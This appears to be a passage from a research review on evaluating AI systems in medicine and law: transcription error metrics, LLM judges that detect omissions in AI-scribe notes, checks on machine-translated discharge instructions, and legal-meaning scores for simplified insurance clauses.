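The medical vocabulary has about 20,000 words for diseases, drugs, treatments and findings. Shor and colleagues chose the weight k and tested the score by showing 18 clinicians 149 sentences about colonoscopies, each with two faulty transcripts, and asking which transcript was less useful. For "Patient elects to go under Propofol sedation", one transcript changed the sedative to Prilosec, a drug for stomach acid, and the other changed "elects" to "selects". With the best weight, k = 0.4, the score matched the majority's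 choice 75.9 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for ordinary BERTScore. When the clinicians agreed more strongly, the rates were closer, at 87.5 and 84.4 percent.

The score does worse when an ordinary word changes the meaning of a medical one. Shor and colleagues give the example of "feeding vessels" becoming "seeding vessels", where only "vessels" is on the medical list. A lost "no" should cause the same problem, but their test provides little evidence on this because they made one transcript in each pair by deleting or replacing a rare word of at least five letters, which excludes "no" and "not". Ellis and colleagues discuss Clinical BERTScore but report no separate result for it.

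In *MedWER*, Behling (2026) goes further and drops every word that isn't on a fixed list of 19,373 medical terms before calculating word error rate. The program treats a name such as "insulin glargine" as one unit, so transcribing it as "insulin lispro" gets the whole name wrong. Because the list is fixed, two laboratories will get the same result from the same transcripts. But only 2.7 percent of the words in the PriMock57 recordings that Behling scored are on the list. "Not" isn't on it, so a transcript could omit every "not" and still have a medical word error rate of zero.

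Other 2026 evaluations also concentrate on medical terms. *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies’ Speech-to-Text Function* uses an error rate for words from a standard clinical vocabulary, and Appen's *Medical Speech-to-Text Benchmark* (2026) ranks seven commercial systems by the share of clinical terms they preserve. These measures can help identify recognisers that confuse drug names, but negation needs a separate test.

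*SITAR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead grades each error by its consequences, using general rather than clinical speech. An error can affect only the wording, change how a listener takes the message, or change the outcome, as when "depart at fifteen" becomes "depart at fifty". The worst error determines the transcript's score band, and further errors can move the score only within that band. Any number of harmless errors therefore counts for less than one that changes the outcome. A language model helps to grade the training examples, and a small model then learns to predict the score, so scoring is repeatable and takes little compute. The small model can still reproduce the larger one's mistakes.

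### Word error rate for whole systems

Word error rate is more useful for comparing systems than for judging single sentences. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2025) tested ten systems on 200 dictated dental summaries, with and without background noise. The system with the lowest word error rate, 3.7 percent, also had the fewest clinically significant errors, defined as errors that change clinical meaning and could affect care. Without background noise, these errors appeared in 2 percent of its transcripts.

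Dragon Professional Anywhere had the highest word error rate, 34 percent, but Dragon Medical One, at 24 percent, had the most clinically significant errors. With background noise, these errors appeared in 66 percent of Dragon Medical One's transcripts. The share of all errors that were clinically significant ranged from 0.21 to 4.15 percent, a twentyfold difference that word error rate doesn't measure.

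A small increase in word error rate can also accompany a large increase in unsafe notes. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added background noise to 272 mock consultations and had a language model turn the transcripts into structured notes. Steady noise, such as office or traffic sounds, raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the share of notes that an LLM judge rated unsafe. One transcript omitted "don't" from "I don't see that larger circular rash", which would put a symptom the patient had denied into the note.

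Jiang and colleagues call the 0.71-percentage-point rise in word error rate negligible. But the consultations lasted over 11 minutes on average, so at the speaking rate in Nolan and Burke's recordings, the rise adds about a dozen errors per consultation, any of which could omit a word like "don't".

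## Facts left out of AI-written consultation notes

An AI scribe drafts a note from a conversation between a clinician and a patient, and the clinician checks and signs it. The draft has to keep what matters from the transcript in far fewer words. Checking for two-way entailment between the full texts doesn't work, because even a good note doesn't imply everything in the transcript. Checking only that the transcript entails the note doesn't work either, because a note that leaves out an important fact can still pass.

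A check can detect an invented dose by comparing the note's wording with the transcript, but to detect a deleted allergy it has to start from the transcript and establish that the note leaves the allergy out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM judges can do this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They cite three audits in which omissions made up 54 to 86 percent of AI scribes' errors. In their companion study, *One note in three* (2026), three commercial scribes wrote 565 notes on 142 simulated consultations. A panel of language models confirmed at least one error in 31 percent of the notes, and the largest group of errors was missing or wrong information about allergies and medication.

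Sebastian Fox, the lead author, works for Composo. According to McKay, in *Composo Secures $2M to Help Enterprises Evaluate AI Applications*, the London start-up sells a platform for assessing the accuracy and quality of AI applications. The company could therefore benefit if customers came to distrust ordinary LLM judges. However, the team released the benchmark, the prompts and nearly all the judgements, so other researchers can check the results.

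### Building notes with a known gap

Fox and colleagues needed pairs of notes that differed by a single fact. They took simulated consultations from two public collections, PriMock57 and ACI-Bench, and wrote others themselves. A language model listed the clinical facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and three further model calls audited the list. The model found 646 of the 650 facts that the researchers had listed for 27 of the consultations they wrote.

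The team used these lists to correct each consultation's note, then made flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. This gave 500 pairs, 298 with an omission and 202 with an added or altered fact. The main evaluation used 495 pairs, including 293 with omissions, and the 112 corrected notes.

Removing a fact completely was hard because 32 percent of the facts appeared in more than one place in the notes. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed a check by other models. In most of the failures, some trace of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally. The benchmark therefore records how much of each fact survives: nothing in 150 of the omission pairs, a fragment in 86 and a full second mention in 57.

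It also grades each fact's importance. An omission is critical if it could plausibly change or delay care, or put the patient at risk. Two models that graded facts without written criteria agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.18. A different pair that used written criteria had a kappa of 0.66.

### Paired scores and single notes

The eight judge designs combined three two-way choices. Some judges checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also checked whether the note left out anything important. Each judge either answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10, and did this either once or eight times with the results combined. All eight designs used the same GPT model with its reasoning turned off.

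The main measure was paired discrimination:

share of pairs in which the flawed note scores lower + ½ × share of ties.

For example, one judge design scored the note with the omission lower than the other note in 27 percent of pairs, the same in 63 percent, and higher in 10 percent. Ties count as half, so its paired discrimination was 0.27 + 0.63/2, or about 0.585. A judge that guessed, or gave every note the same score, would get 0.5.

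Across the eight designs, paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. The low end of the omission range is not very informative, because four designs checked only whether the transcript supported the note, a test that gives no basis for penalising omissions. The table shows the four that also checked for missing information.

| Judge's answer | Paired, added or altered facts | Paired, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
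|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Yes or no, eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Score, once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Even these paired scores overstate how well the judge would work in a hospital, which has only one version of each note. Comparing two nearly identical copies removes all the other differences between notes, such as length and style. If a judge's score drops from 9.4 to 9.2 whenever an allergy is left out, the judge gets full marks on the paired measure. But if many complete notes also score 9.2, the hospital can't use that score to identify the notes with omissions. The last two columns of the table are closer to real use. The scoring designs flagged notes with omissions about as often as clean ones, and the yes-or-no designs flagged almost a third of the clean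 notes.

The result for single notes depends on the model, though. With the score-once prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 20 percent of the notes with omissions and 2 percent of the clean ones. It still scored far lower on omissions (0.683 on the paired measure) than on added or altered facts (0.961). Gemini can't run with its reasoning fully off, which may explain part of its advantage. On a smaller set of pairs, letting the GPT model reason at length raised its paired score on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670.

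### Remedies that did not work

The prompt for Composo's production judge includes the line "Omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line lowered the share of notes with omissions that the judge flagged from 16.4 to 13.1 percent. Adding an instruction to report important omissions raised the share to 25.6 percent, while false alarms stayed at 12.1 percent. This was the most useful wording change, but it brought the paired score only to 0.556.

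Asking eight times instead of once raised the paired score by an average of 0.036. Fox and colleagues also tried GEPA, the program that wrote the prompt for the transcription-error judge. Its new prompt for the best of the eight designs raised the paired score by 0.004 on 47 consultations held back for the final test. In another run, the new prompt scored 5.2 points higher than the original on the 20 consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on the held-back ones.

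One of GEPA's earlier prompts required the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The prompt did poorly at first, probably because the judge had no room to reason and so could not follow it.

### Checking the note fact by fact

That prompt became one of the study's two successful methods when the judge had more room to reason. The judge lists and checks the facts in a single call, then scores the note out of 10. The method flags any note that scores below 10 in at least two of three runs.

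The other method is a pipeline. One model lists the facts without access to the note, and another removes weak entries and grades the rest by importance. The judge then checks whether each fact is in the note. This gives it something definite to look for, such as the clindamycin allergy, instead of the open question of whether anything is missing. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

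This rule works much better than averaging the verdicts, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes an average. At the same false alarm rate of 2.1 percent, the rule caught 20.6 percent of the omissions in the held-back consultations, compared with 7.6 percent for the average. Judging each fact separately improved discrimination more than supplying the list did. When the judge was given the list but still produced one overall score, its paired discrimination rose from 0.570 to 0.634. A two-step version of the pipeline that gave a verdict on each fact reached 0.786.

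On the full benchmark, the pipeline flagged 24.6 percent of the notes with omissions and 2.7 percent of the clean notes. The single prompt flagged 36.9 percent and 6.2 percent. For critical omissions, the detection rate was 39.7 percent with the pipeline and 58.9 percent with the prompt. The pipeline costs $0.45 a note, about ten times as much as a single prompt call, but it identifies the missing fact, so a clinician can check it quickly. Detecting invented facts requires a second judge, because adding a false statement to a note doesn't remove anything from the list of facts the pipeline checks.

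Both methods still miss most omissions, but people may not do much better. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. The physicians caught other errors at about the same rate.

The pipeline lists facts in much the same way as the benchmark's makers did, so the test may favour it. Fox and colleagues respond that a simpler recipe, with its own prompts and a different model for listing facts, got a paired score of 0.801 on the same pairs. This is good evidence that the gain doesn't depend on matching prompts, but it doesn't show that a clinician would want all the listed facts in the note. No independent clinician has checked the omission labels, though Fox, a physician, reviewed the ten notes where the pipeline disagreed with the best ordinary judge, without knowing which had given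 which verdict, and sided with the pipeline on all ten.

A better model may also help as much as a better procedure. When Fox and colleagues applied the flag-below-10 rule to Gemini's score-once judge, it caught 44.9 percent of the omissions with 9.6 percent false alarms. They warn that this threshold may not work on other notes, and their own methods had that problem on notes from the three commercial scribes.

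| Method | Benchmark: detection | Benchmark: false alarms | Commercial notes: detection | Commercial notes: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

The commercial notes left out more facts throughout, so a rule that flags any gap flagged many more notes. Some of these false alarms are probably real omissions that the earlier census missed. With a stricter cut-off of 8, the single prompt caught 32.2 percent with 5.2 percent false alarms. This beat the ordinary judge's result, but by much less than on the benchmark.

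### Facts that survive under another heading

Both methods fail when the main statement of a fact is missing but the note repeats the fact elsewhere. In one pair, the examination section no longer records an important finding, but the doctor's impression still refers to it. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 pairs of this kind. The single prompt flagged four, or 7 percent, about the same as its false alarm rate.

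When an edit deletes one mention of a fact but leaves another elsewhere in the note, whether a check is wrong to accept it depends on how people use the note. A clinician who reads the whole note should find the remaining mention. In 37 of the 61 pairs of this kind that Fox and colleagues built, it was in the assessment and plan, where the doctor gives the diagnosis and says what should happen next. But in 55 of the 61, it was under a different heading from the deleted one. If the note mentions an allergy only in the plan, a pharmacist who reads only the allergy list will miss it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but they haven't tested this.

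### Moving a sentence without changing it

The heading above a sentence can also determine what it means. "Stop warfarin" is an instruction in the plan, but in the patient's history it could read as something an earlier doctor advised. Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (*Objectify, Don't Delete*, 2026) tested such changes by planting eleven kinds of defect in 40 notes from ACI-Bench. They work for Suki AI, which sells an AI scribe.

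Moving a sentence from the assessment and plan to the history did not change single-word ROUGE, because both versions contain the same words. BERTScore fell by 0.017. An LLM judge asked specifically about plans and diagnoses in the history found 27 of the 28 moved sentences. Deleting a detail such as a dose or the side of the body from the whole note lowered ROUGE by only 0.007. A judge that checked the note against a list of facts from the transcript found 30 of 36 such deletions, which further supports checking fact by fact. But that judge also reported omissions in almost every unaltered note, so a hospital could not use its flags alone to decide which notes to review.

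Gupta and colleagues also compared broad and narrow checks for misplaced text. With the single broad check "Content is in the wrong section of the note", the judge found all 126 planted sentences but also flagged 28 of the 40 unaltered notes (70 percent). With four narrower checks, each covering one kind of misplacement, it found 109 of the 126, and each check flagged between 2 and 26 percent of the unaltered notes.

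Part of this difference came from the narrow checks' more detailed prompts, so the researchers gave the narrow checks and the broad question the same rules and examples. They then calculated Youden's J, which is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, J averaged 0.81 for the narrow checks and was 0.62 for the broad question. But when a flag from any narrow check counted against the whole note, their combined J fell to 0.51. The broad question is therefore better for deciding which notes need review, though narrow checks are better for locating a particular defect.

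Planted defects are also easier to find than natural ones. When clinicians marked misplaced sentences in the original notes, the narrow checks found only 13 percent of them, and 24 percent of the checks' flags matched a clinician's mark.

### Errors in the reference notes

The reference notes that researchers treat as correct often omit facts too. Fox and colleagues used a language model to compare 98 clinician-written reference notes with their transcripts. All 98 had at least one material discrepancy, meaning one that could change how someone understands or manages the patient's case. The average was 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench. Most of the discrepancies were missing facts, but some notes recorded a tentative diagnosis as definite, as when a doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion" and the note listed the bruise without the doubt.

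The 100 percent figure alone could be misleading, because the auditing model was strict and the PriMock57 notes are short by design. But clinicians found similar problems when they reviewed 40 ACI-Bench notes for Gupta and colleagues. All 40 notes inappropriately left out at least one fact from the conversation, and 32 had at least one unsupported sentence. Overall, 17.8 percent of the facts were missing and 5.4 percent of the sentences were unsupported. These figures were calculated after an adjudicator, who could see the LLM judges' verdicts, settled the disagreements. Before adjudication, the clinicians marked 16.2 percent of the facts as missing but only 2.3 percent of the sentences as unsupported.

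Facts missing from the reference note can make a worse draft score higher. Suppose a conversation contains ten important facts and the reference note records eight. A draft with the same eight gets a perfect F1. A draft with all ten has a recall of 8/8 but a precision of 8/10, because two of its facts aren't in the reference, so its F1 is 0.89. Errors in the reference note have a similar effect. One ACI-Bench note describes an examination of the left wrist, although the patient came in with pain in the right arm, so a draft with the correct side would lose marks.

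The gaps also affect the false alarm rates above, because some of the "unaltered" notes that the broad question flagged may really have had text in the wrong section. Fox and colleagues avoided much of this problem by correcting their reference notes first, though 17 of the 98 still failed their strictest check.

### Disagreement about what a complete text needs

Clinicians and LLM judges often disagree about which omissions matter. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues studied this in chatbot answers to patients' medical questions (*Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, 2026). They count an answer as incomplete if missing information could lead to an unsafe decision or delay necessary care.

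They tested three language models as judges, with several scoring schemes, and measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen complete answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen incomplete one. Unlike paired discrimination, AUC compares unrelated texts, so it is closer to real use. AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. To catch 90 percent of the incomplete answers using these scores, clinicians would still have to read 90 to 92 percent of all answers. Adding worked examples to the prompt mostly made the judges flag more answers and had a mixed effect on AUC.

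Even when a language-model judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their main reasons were the same in only 24.6 percent of cases and entirely different in 30.2 percent, according to a second model that compared their explanations. For an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about dropping a weight on the abdomen. The judge's explanation cited missing advice on when to stop and seek care, and on conditions such as preeclampsia that make the exercise unsafe. Those omissions seem at least as serious, so a mismatch doesn't always mean the judge was wrong. Clinicians also disagree with each other. Fox and colleagues cite a study of scribe notes in which ten clinicians' agreement on whether a judge's flags were genuine was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement.

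*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a broader review of 134 studies published up to February 2026, reports more favourable results for LLM judges. In the 13 studies with suitable figures, judges agreed with experts 66 to 96 percent of the time, with a median of 83 percent. The median kappa across ten studies was 0.78. Agreement tended to be higher when the task was narrow and the scoring criteria were explicit.

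These results are compatible with poor detection of omissions. In the census of commercial scribes, 87 of the 565 notes had a confirmed omission, so a judge that passed every note would be right about 85 percent of them while catching no omissions. Kappa corrects for this, but it can be high on ordinary material and fall on altered text. In one study in the review, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it checked medical concepts, but 0.24 when the researchers had deliberately altered them.

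## Machine-translated hospital discharge instructions

Patients leaving an emergency department usually get written instructions about their diagnosis, medicines and follow-up. Hospitals often have leaflets on common illnesses in several languages, but these don't include details specific to one patient, such as which clinic to visit on Thursday and what records to bring. According to *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (2021), emergency departments frequently have no way to order a written translation of such text, so many clinicians use machine translation. Many patients get the English version. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which only 8 percent of patients who preferred another language received instructions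 in it.

### Two checks for a doctor who cannot read the translation

One option is quality estimation, in which a model uses the original and the translation to predict how a person would rate the translation. It needs no reference translation, so it works on text that nobody has translated. But developers train these models on general quality ratings or on how much editors had to correct, and neither measures harm to a patient.

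The other option is back-translation, in which the doctor has the software translate the translated text (for example, Chinese) back into English and compares the two English versions. Researchers also use back-translation as one step in formally validating translated questionnaires.

Back-translation can hide an error because the second translation may correct it. *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) gives an example from a farm machinery manual. In the English text, used oil "must be collected". Oksanen's team weakened this to "should" in the Estonian version, but a model trained on such manuals translated it back into English as "must", so someone reading only the English would have missed the change.

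Back-translation can also introduce errors that aren't in the translation itself. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) includes a sentence telling a patient that "you had a loss of consciousness after getting an IV placed". Google Translate put it into Chinese and then back into English as "you lose consciousness after the vein injection". The present tense makes the fainting sound like a regular reaction, but the Chinese verb has a particle that marks a completed event, so this error arose in the translation back into English. "Vein injection" does reflect the Chinese, which refers to placing an injection rather than a line. A doctor who knows no Chinese can't tell which of these differences is in the text the patient will read.

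### The 2023 experiment with physicians

Mehandru and colleagues tested both checks on 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The researchers used Google Translate to translate 28 sentences from real emergency discharge instructions into Chinese. They favoured complex sentences and words with several meanings, so errors were more common than usual. Three bilingual physicians judged whether each translation conveyed the meaning and agreed on its clinical risk, from insignificant to life-threatening.

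The participants first decided without help whether they would give each translation to a patient who reads only Chinese. They then went through the sentences again, 30 of them with a quality label and 35 with a back-translation. The label came from COMET-QE, a model that gives scores between −1 and 1. The researchers set the cut-offs between the three labels at 0.072 and 0.101, using one bilingual physician's ratings of 125 other sentences. The middle band is so narrow that a small change in the score could move a translation from the lowest label to the highest.

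| Label | Translations | Moderate risk or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning consistent with the source | 14 | 2 |
| Most of the meaning retained | 10 | 5 |
| Only some of the meaning preserved | 4 | 2 |

COMET-QE therefore wrongly accepted two of the nine risky translations, both of moderate risk. The score was still informative, since half of the translations not labelled "consistent" were risky, compared with one in seven of those that were. In an earlier study of Google Translate, 2 percent of Spanish sentences and 8 percent of Chinese sentences in discharge instructions carried a risk of clinically significant harm. If COMET-QE's error rates applied to ordinary Chinese translations, the risk would fall from 8 percent overall to about 3 percent among sentences labelled "consistent". This is a rough estimate because it is based on only nine risky translations.

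The label also improved the physicians' decisions overall. Mehandru and colleagues scored a decision made with confidence c, from 1 to 5, as +c/5 if it was right and −c/5 if it was wrong. With the label, the average score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 percent of the maximum. With back-translation, it rose from 7.9 to 8.6 percent, which could easily be chance. Practice probably doesn't explain the label group's gain, because both groups had seen the sentences before and only that group clearly improved.

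Yet back-translation worked much better on the dangerous sentences. The table shows how many physicians made the right decision about some of the translations.

| Subject of the sentence | Risk of the translation | With back-translation | With quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy and its drugs | life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | high | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons draining a knee | high | 91% | 37% |
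| Drinking enough fluids | moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Cause of a fainting episode | moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Avoiding ibuprofen and aspirin | mild | 31% | 23% |

Part of this advantage may be general caution. A doctor who refused every translation would be right about all the dangerous ones, and a clumsy back-translation gives reasons to refuse. This explanation fits the finding that physicians with quality labels did better on the adequate translations. Refusing a good translation may also leave the patient with nothing readable to take home. The experiment made refusal easier by telling physicians to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the text with the patient.

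### The seizure instructions

The epilepsy sentence shows why the type of feedback matters. The English gives the diagnosis as "epilepsy with breakthrough seizures", meaning seizures that occur despite treatment. It recommends resuming zonisamide and carbamazepine and adding "1 week of clonazepam bridge", a short course of clonazepam to protect the patient until the other two drugs take effect.

A human translation of the Chinese gives the diagnosis as "seizure of seizure" and the third drug as "Clonazepam-am-bridge". The Chinese keeps the first two drugs and the one-week duration, so a check that compared only numbers would accept it. But it doesn't tell the patient that the condition is epilepsy, and the patient may not recognise the third drug or understand its purpose. A patient who skipped that drug could have another seizure.

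COMET-QE gave this translation its lowest label, but one in five physicians who saw that label would still have handed over the translation, compared with one in 35 of those who saw the back-translation. The label indicates that some meaning is missing but not what, so a physician could assume the loss was minor.

The sentences about the antibiotics and the knee got the middle label. Of the physicians who saw each sentence, 47 percent would have given patients the one about antibiotics and 63 percent the one about the knee. A translation that keeps most of the meaning can still lose the instructions for taking a drug.

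### Detecting critical errors

Critical-error detection is meant to catch only mistakes with serious consequences, such as a removed negation or a wrong number. It became a shared task at WMT, a machine-translation conference, in 2021. According to Oksanen, the best English-to-German system had a Matthews correlation of only 0.55, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Oksanen also cites a test in which a strong quality-estimation model missed removed negations and antonyms.

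Oksanen's own experiment compared back-translation with a checker that reads the English source and the translation together and reports any difference. Both methods used the same small 1.7-billion-parameter language model, and the test contained 5,332 errors planted in farm-machinery manuals in 24 languages. For back-translation, an error counted as detected if it was still visible in the back-translated English.

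| Planted error | Back-translation, general model | Back-translation, trained on manuals | Checker, trained on planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Must" weakened to "should" or "may" | 94% | 30% | 96% |
| Negation removed | 85% | 66% | 98% |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 70% | 60% | 93% |
| Number changed | 97% | 93% | 85% |
| Unit changed | 100% | 88% | 62% |

Training the back-translator on the manufacturer's own manuals made it hide more errors, even though its translation quality scores rose, probably because it learned the usual wording of English manuals. These often use "must" where other languages use a plain imperative, so the model restored "must" even when the translation used "should". Nobody has run this test on discharge instructions, but they also reuse a lot of text, so training a back-translator on a hospital's own documents could carry the same risk.

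Automating the comparison of the two English versions can add another error. When Oksanen tried a model called Clef as a judge, it treated most pairs of "must" and "should" as equivalent, so it missed weakened obligations that a human reader could see.

The trained checker did well on words but poorly on some numbers. Depending on the training run, it caught only 4 to 55 percent of numbers that were ten times too small, which could be very serious in a drug dose. A simple rule that compares numbers and units caught all the planted changes of both kinds, but it also flagged 38 percent of harmless edits, such as a different thousands separator. Oksanen reviewed 20 unaltered Finnish passages that the trained checker had flagged and found that 19 were false rejections, mostly because Finnish expresses duties and prohibitions differently.

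A newer quality-estimation model, xCOMET, highlights suspected translation errors and grades their severity. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested these highlights on English speakers deciding whether to share Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance. The 73 participants each judged 20 translations, half of them unsafe to share, first alone and then with one of four kinds of help. The highlights did not significantly improve their decisions. Explanations written by a language model, back-translations, and tables of questions with answers taken from both texts all did.

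This doesn't show that xCOMET missed the errors. The highlights appeared only on the Spanish text, which the participants couldn't read, so even a correct highlight was little help to them. The tables helped most, but their "Spanish" answers came from a back-translation, so any error hidden by the back-translation would not appear in the table.

### Harm rates by language

How much these checks matter depends on how often the translations are wrong, which varies widely by language. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, compared Microsoft's Azure AI Translator with professional translators on 34 sets of instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital. The hospital's informatics leaders preferred this dedicated translation model to an LLM because they worried that an LLM would invent content.

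Other translators, who didn't know which version they were reading, scored 148 sections of 30 to 80 words. An error was "clinically impactful" if they expected it to delay care, impair care or harm the patient. For example, one translation told parents to check the position of the "test tube", instead of the nasogastric tube, before each feeding. Another left out the instruction to take rescue medication.

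| Language | Sections, machine | Sections, professional | Whole instructions, machine | Whole instructions, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The Spanish figure agrees well with the older rate of 2 percent per sentence, which would put a harmful sentence in about 8 percent of four-sentence sections. The same calculation for Chinese gives 28 percent, far below the 52 percent found. The newer study defined harm more broadly, and its Chinese scorers may have been strict, since they also found impactful errors in a fifth of the professionally translated sections.

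Studies of LLMs report better results, though on narrower tests. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 3.5 translated 100 real sets of instructions into Spanish. Two physicians and two medical interpreters gave the translations nearly perfect ratings. One reviewer marked one translation substandard for rendering "concussion" as "conmoción cerebral", but a second review accepted the term as a normal Spanish equivalent. The study found no harmful translations, but with a sample of 100, the true rate could still be up to about 3 percent.

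Wu, Mackey and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate on four sets of instructions, with a professional translator for each language. Copilot and Google Translate each produced two potentially harmful sets out of four in Albanian and one in Portuguese. None of the Vietnamese translations was rated potentially harmful, nor was any of ChatGPT-4's twelve translations. Twelve is too few to rule out a harm rate of one in five, and the paper cites another study that found an unacceptably high error rate for ChatGPT in Vietnamese. Both of these 2026 studies used models available in 2024, so current models may do better, but the studies' Spanish results can't replace tests in Somali.

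### The US rule on human review

American law doesn't let hospitals rely on an automated check alone for important text. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and a 2024 rule under it covers machine translation. Under *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, "the translation must be reviewed by a qualified human translator" when the text is "critical to the rights, benefits, or meaningful access" of a person with limited English, when "accuracy is essential", or when the source contains "complex, non-literal or technical language".

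The rule doesn't ban machine translation or mention discharge instructions by name, but accuracy is clearly essential in directions for taking a drug. A doctor who can't read Chinese isn't a qualified translator, so neither a good quality score nor a clean back-translation would satisfy the rule.

This part of the rule was still in the code on July 20, 2026. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down some of the 2024 provisions, but only to the extent that they expanded the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirmed that the other provisions "remain in force". The executive order making English the official language of the United States did not remove the duty either. KFF's *Designating English as the Official Language of the United States*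 notes that health providers are still subject to other laws requiring language services.

Practice may differ from the law. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2026) lists overreliance on machine translation among the recurring problems in access to services. One reason is the time professional translation takes, which Martos and colleagues report is commonly several days, and 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional cases. The code also requires language services to be timely. Reviewing a machine translation should be quicker than translating from scratch, and an automated check could direct the translator to the most suspicious passages first, but the rule makes no exception for passages the check has accepted.

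## Statutes and insurance clauses rewritten in plain language

A reader who relies on a language model's plain-language version of an insurance clause may discover a mistake only when making a claim. Mistakes can also cost the company money. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot misled a passenger about bereavement fares.

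### Ordinary synonyms with different legal meanings

Replacing a hard word with an easier synonym is a standard way to simplify text, but in law it can change what a clause covers. Beauchemin and colleagues give the example of "automobile" and "vehicle" in Quebec. In conversation the two are nearly interchangeable. In law, an automobile moves by mechanical force, while a vehicle can also move by human force, so a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile. If a policy covers damage caused by an automobile and the plain version says "vehicle", a reader could wrongly expect it to cover a collision with a cyclist.

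The exact definitions depend on the statute. Quebec's *Automobile Insurance Act* (1977) defines an automobile as a vehicle that runs on any power other than muscle and is adapted for public highways but not for rails. According to a tax bulletin from Publications du Québec, the Highway Safety Code has a third term, "road vehicle", which means a motor vehicle suitable for highways and excludes power-assisted bicycles. "Road vehicle" is thus closer in meaning to "automobile" than to "vehicle", even though it contains the word "vehicle". An embedding model trained on everyday text is unlikely to distinguish the three terms.

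Beauchemin and colleagues separate legal meaning from ordinary meaning. They define legal meaning as how well the new text "conveys the legal details and exceptions and does not misrepresent the law". A rewrite can preserve legal meaning if it drops a polite phrase, but not if it drops a maximum coverage amount.

### How law students rated simplified clauses

The team had GPT-4 Turbo simplify 297 passages from standard car and home insurance forms used in Quebec. Five law students then rated from 1 to 10 how well each result kept the legal meaning. They first chose a band: 7 to 10 for accurate, 2 to 6 for imprecise, or 1 for plainly wrong. They then subtracted one point from the top of the band for each error, so an accurate rewrite with two errors got 8. Errors could be invented facts, omissions, inconsistent terms or contradictions of the original.

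In one passage, the original removes an exclusion "under the following conditions", while GPT-4's version has "under certain conditions", so the reader doesn't learn that the policy goes on to list them. Under the rating guidelines, alternating between "automobile" and "vehicle" in a clause counts as a consistency error, but replacing "automobile" with "vehicle" throughout does not. A student could still mark the replacement down as a different kind of error.

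Beauchemin and colleagues then trained a small French language model, JUDGEBERT, to predict the students' average rating. On clauses held back for testing, its scores had a Pearson correlation (r) of 0.74 with the students' ratings, compared with 0.46 for BERTScore. A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The comparison gives JUDGEBERT an advantage, because all but one of the rival scores used models built for English.

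### Why the two usual checks can't expose an overlap score

The team also ran two sanity checks. A good metric should score two identical sentences at least 99 percent and two unrelated sentences at most 1 percent. JUDGEBERT at first failed both checks on every pair. After the team added 594 identical and unrelated pairs to its training data, it passed both on every pair.

Its correlation also rose to 0.97, but mostly because the test set now contained the same kinds of easy pairs. BERTScore rose from 0.46 to 0.94 on the enlarged test set without retraining.

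Baral (2026) objects in *LEXFLIP* that comparing a score on identical and unrelated pairs of texts can't show whether it measures legal meaning or counts shared words. Unrelated pairs differ in both wording and meaning, so either kind of score will be lower for them than for identical pairs.

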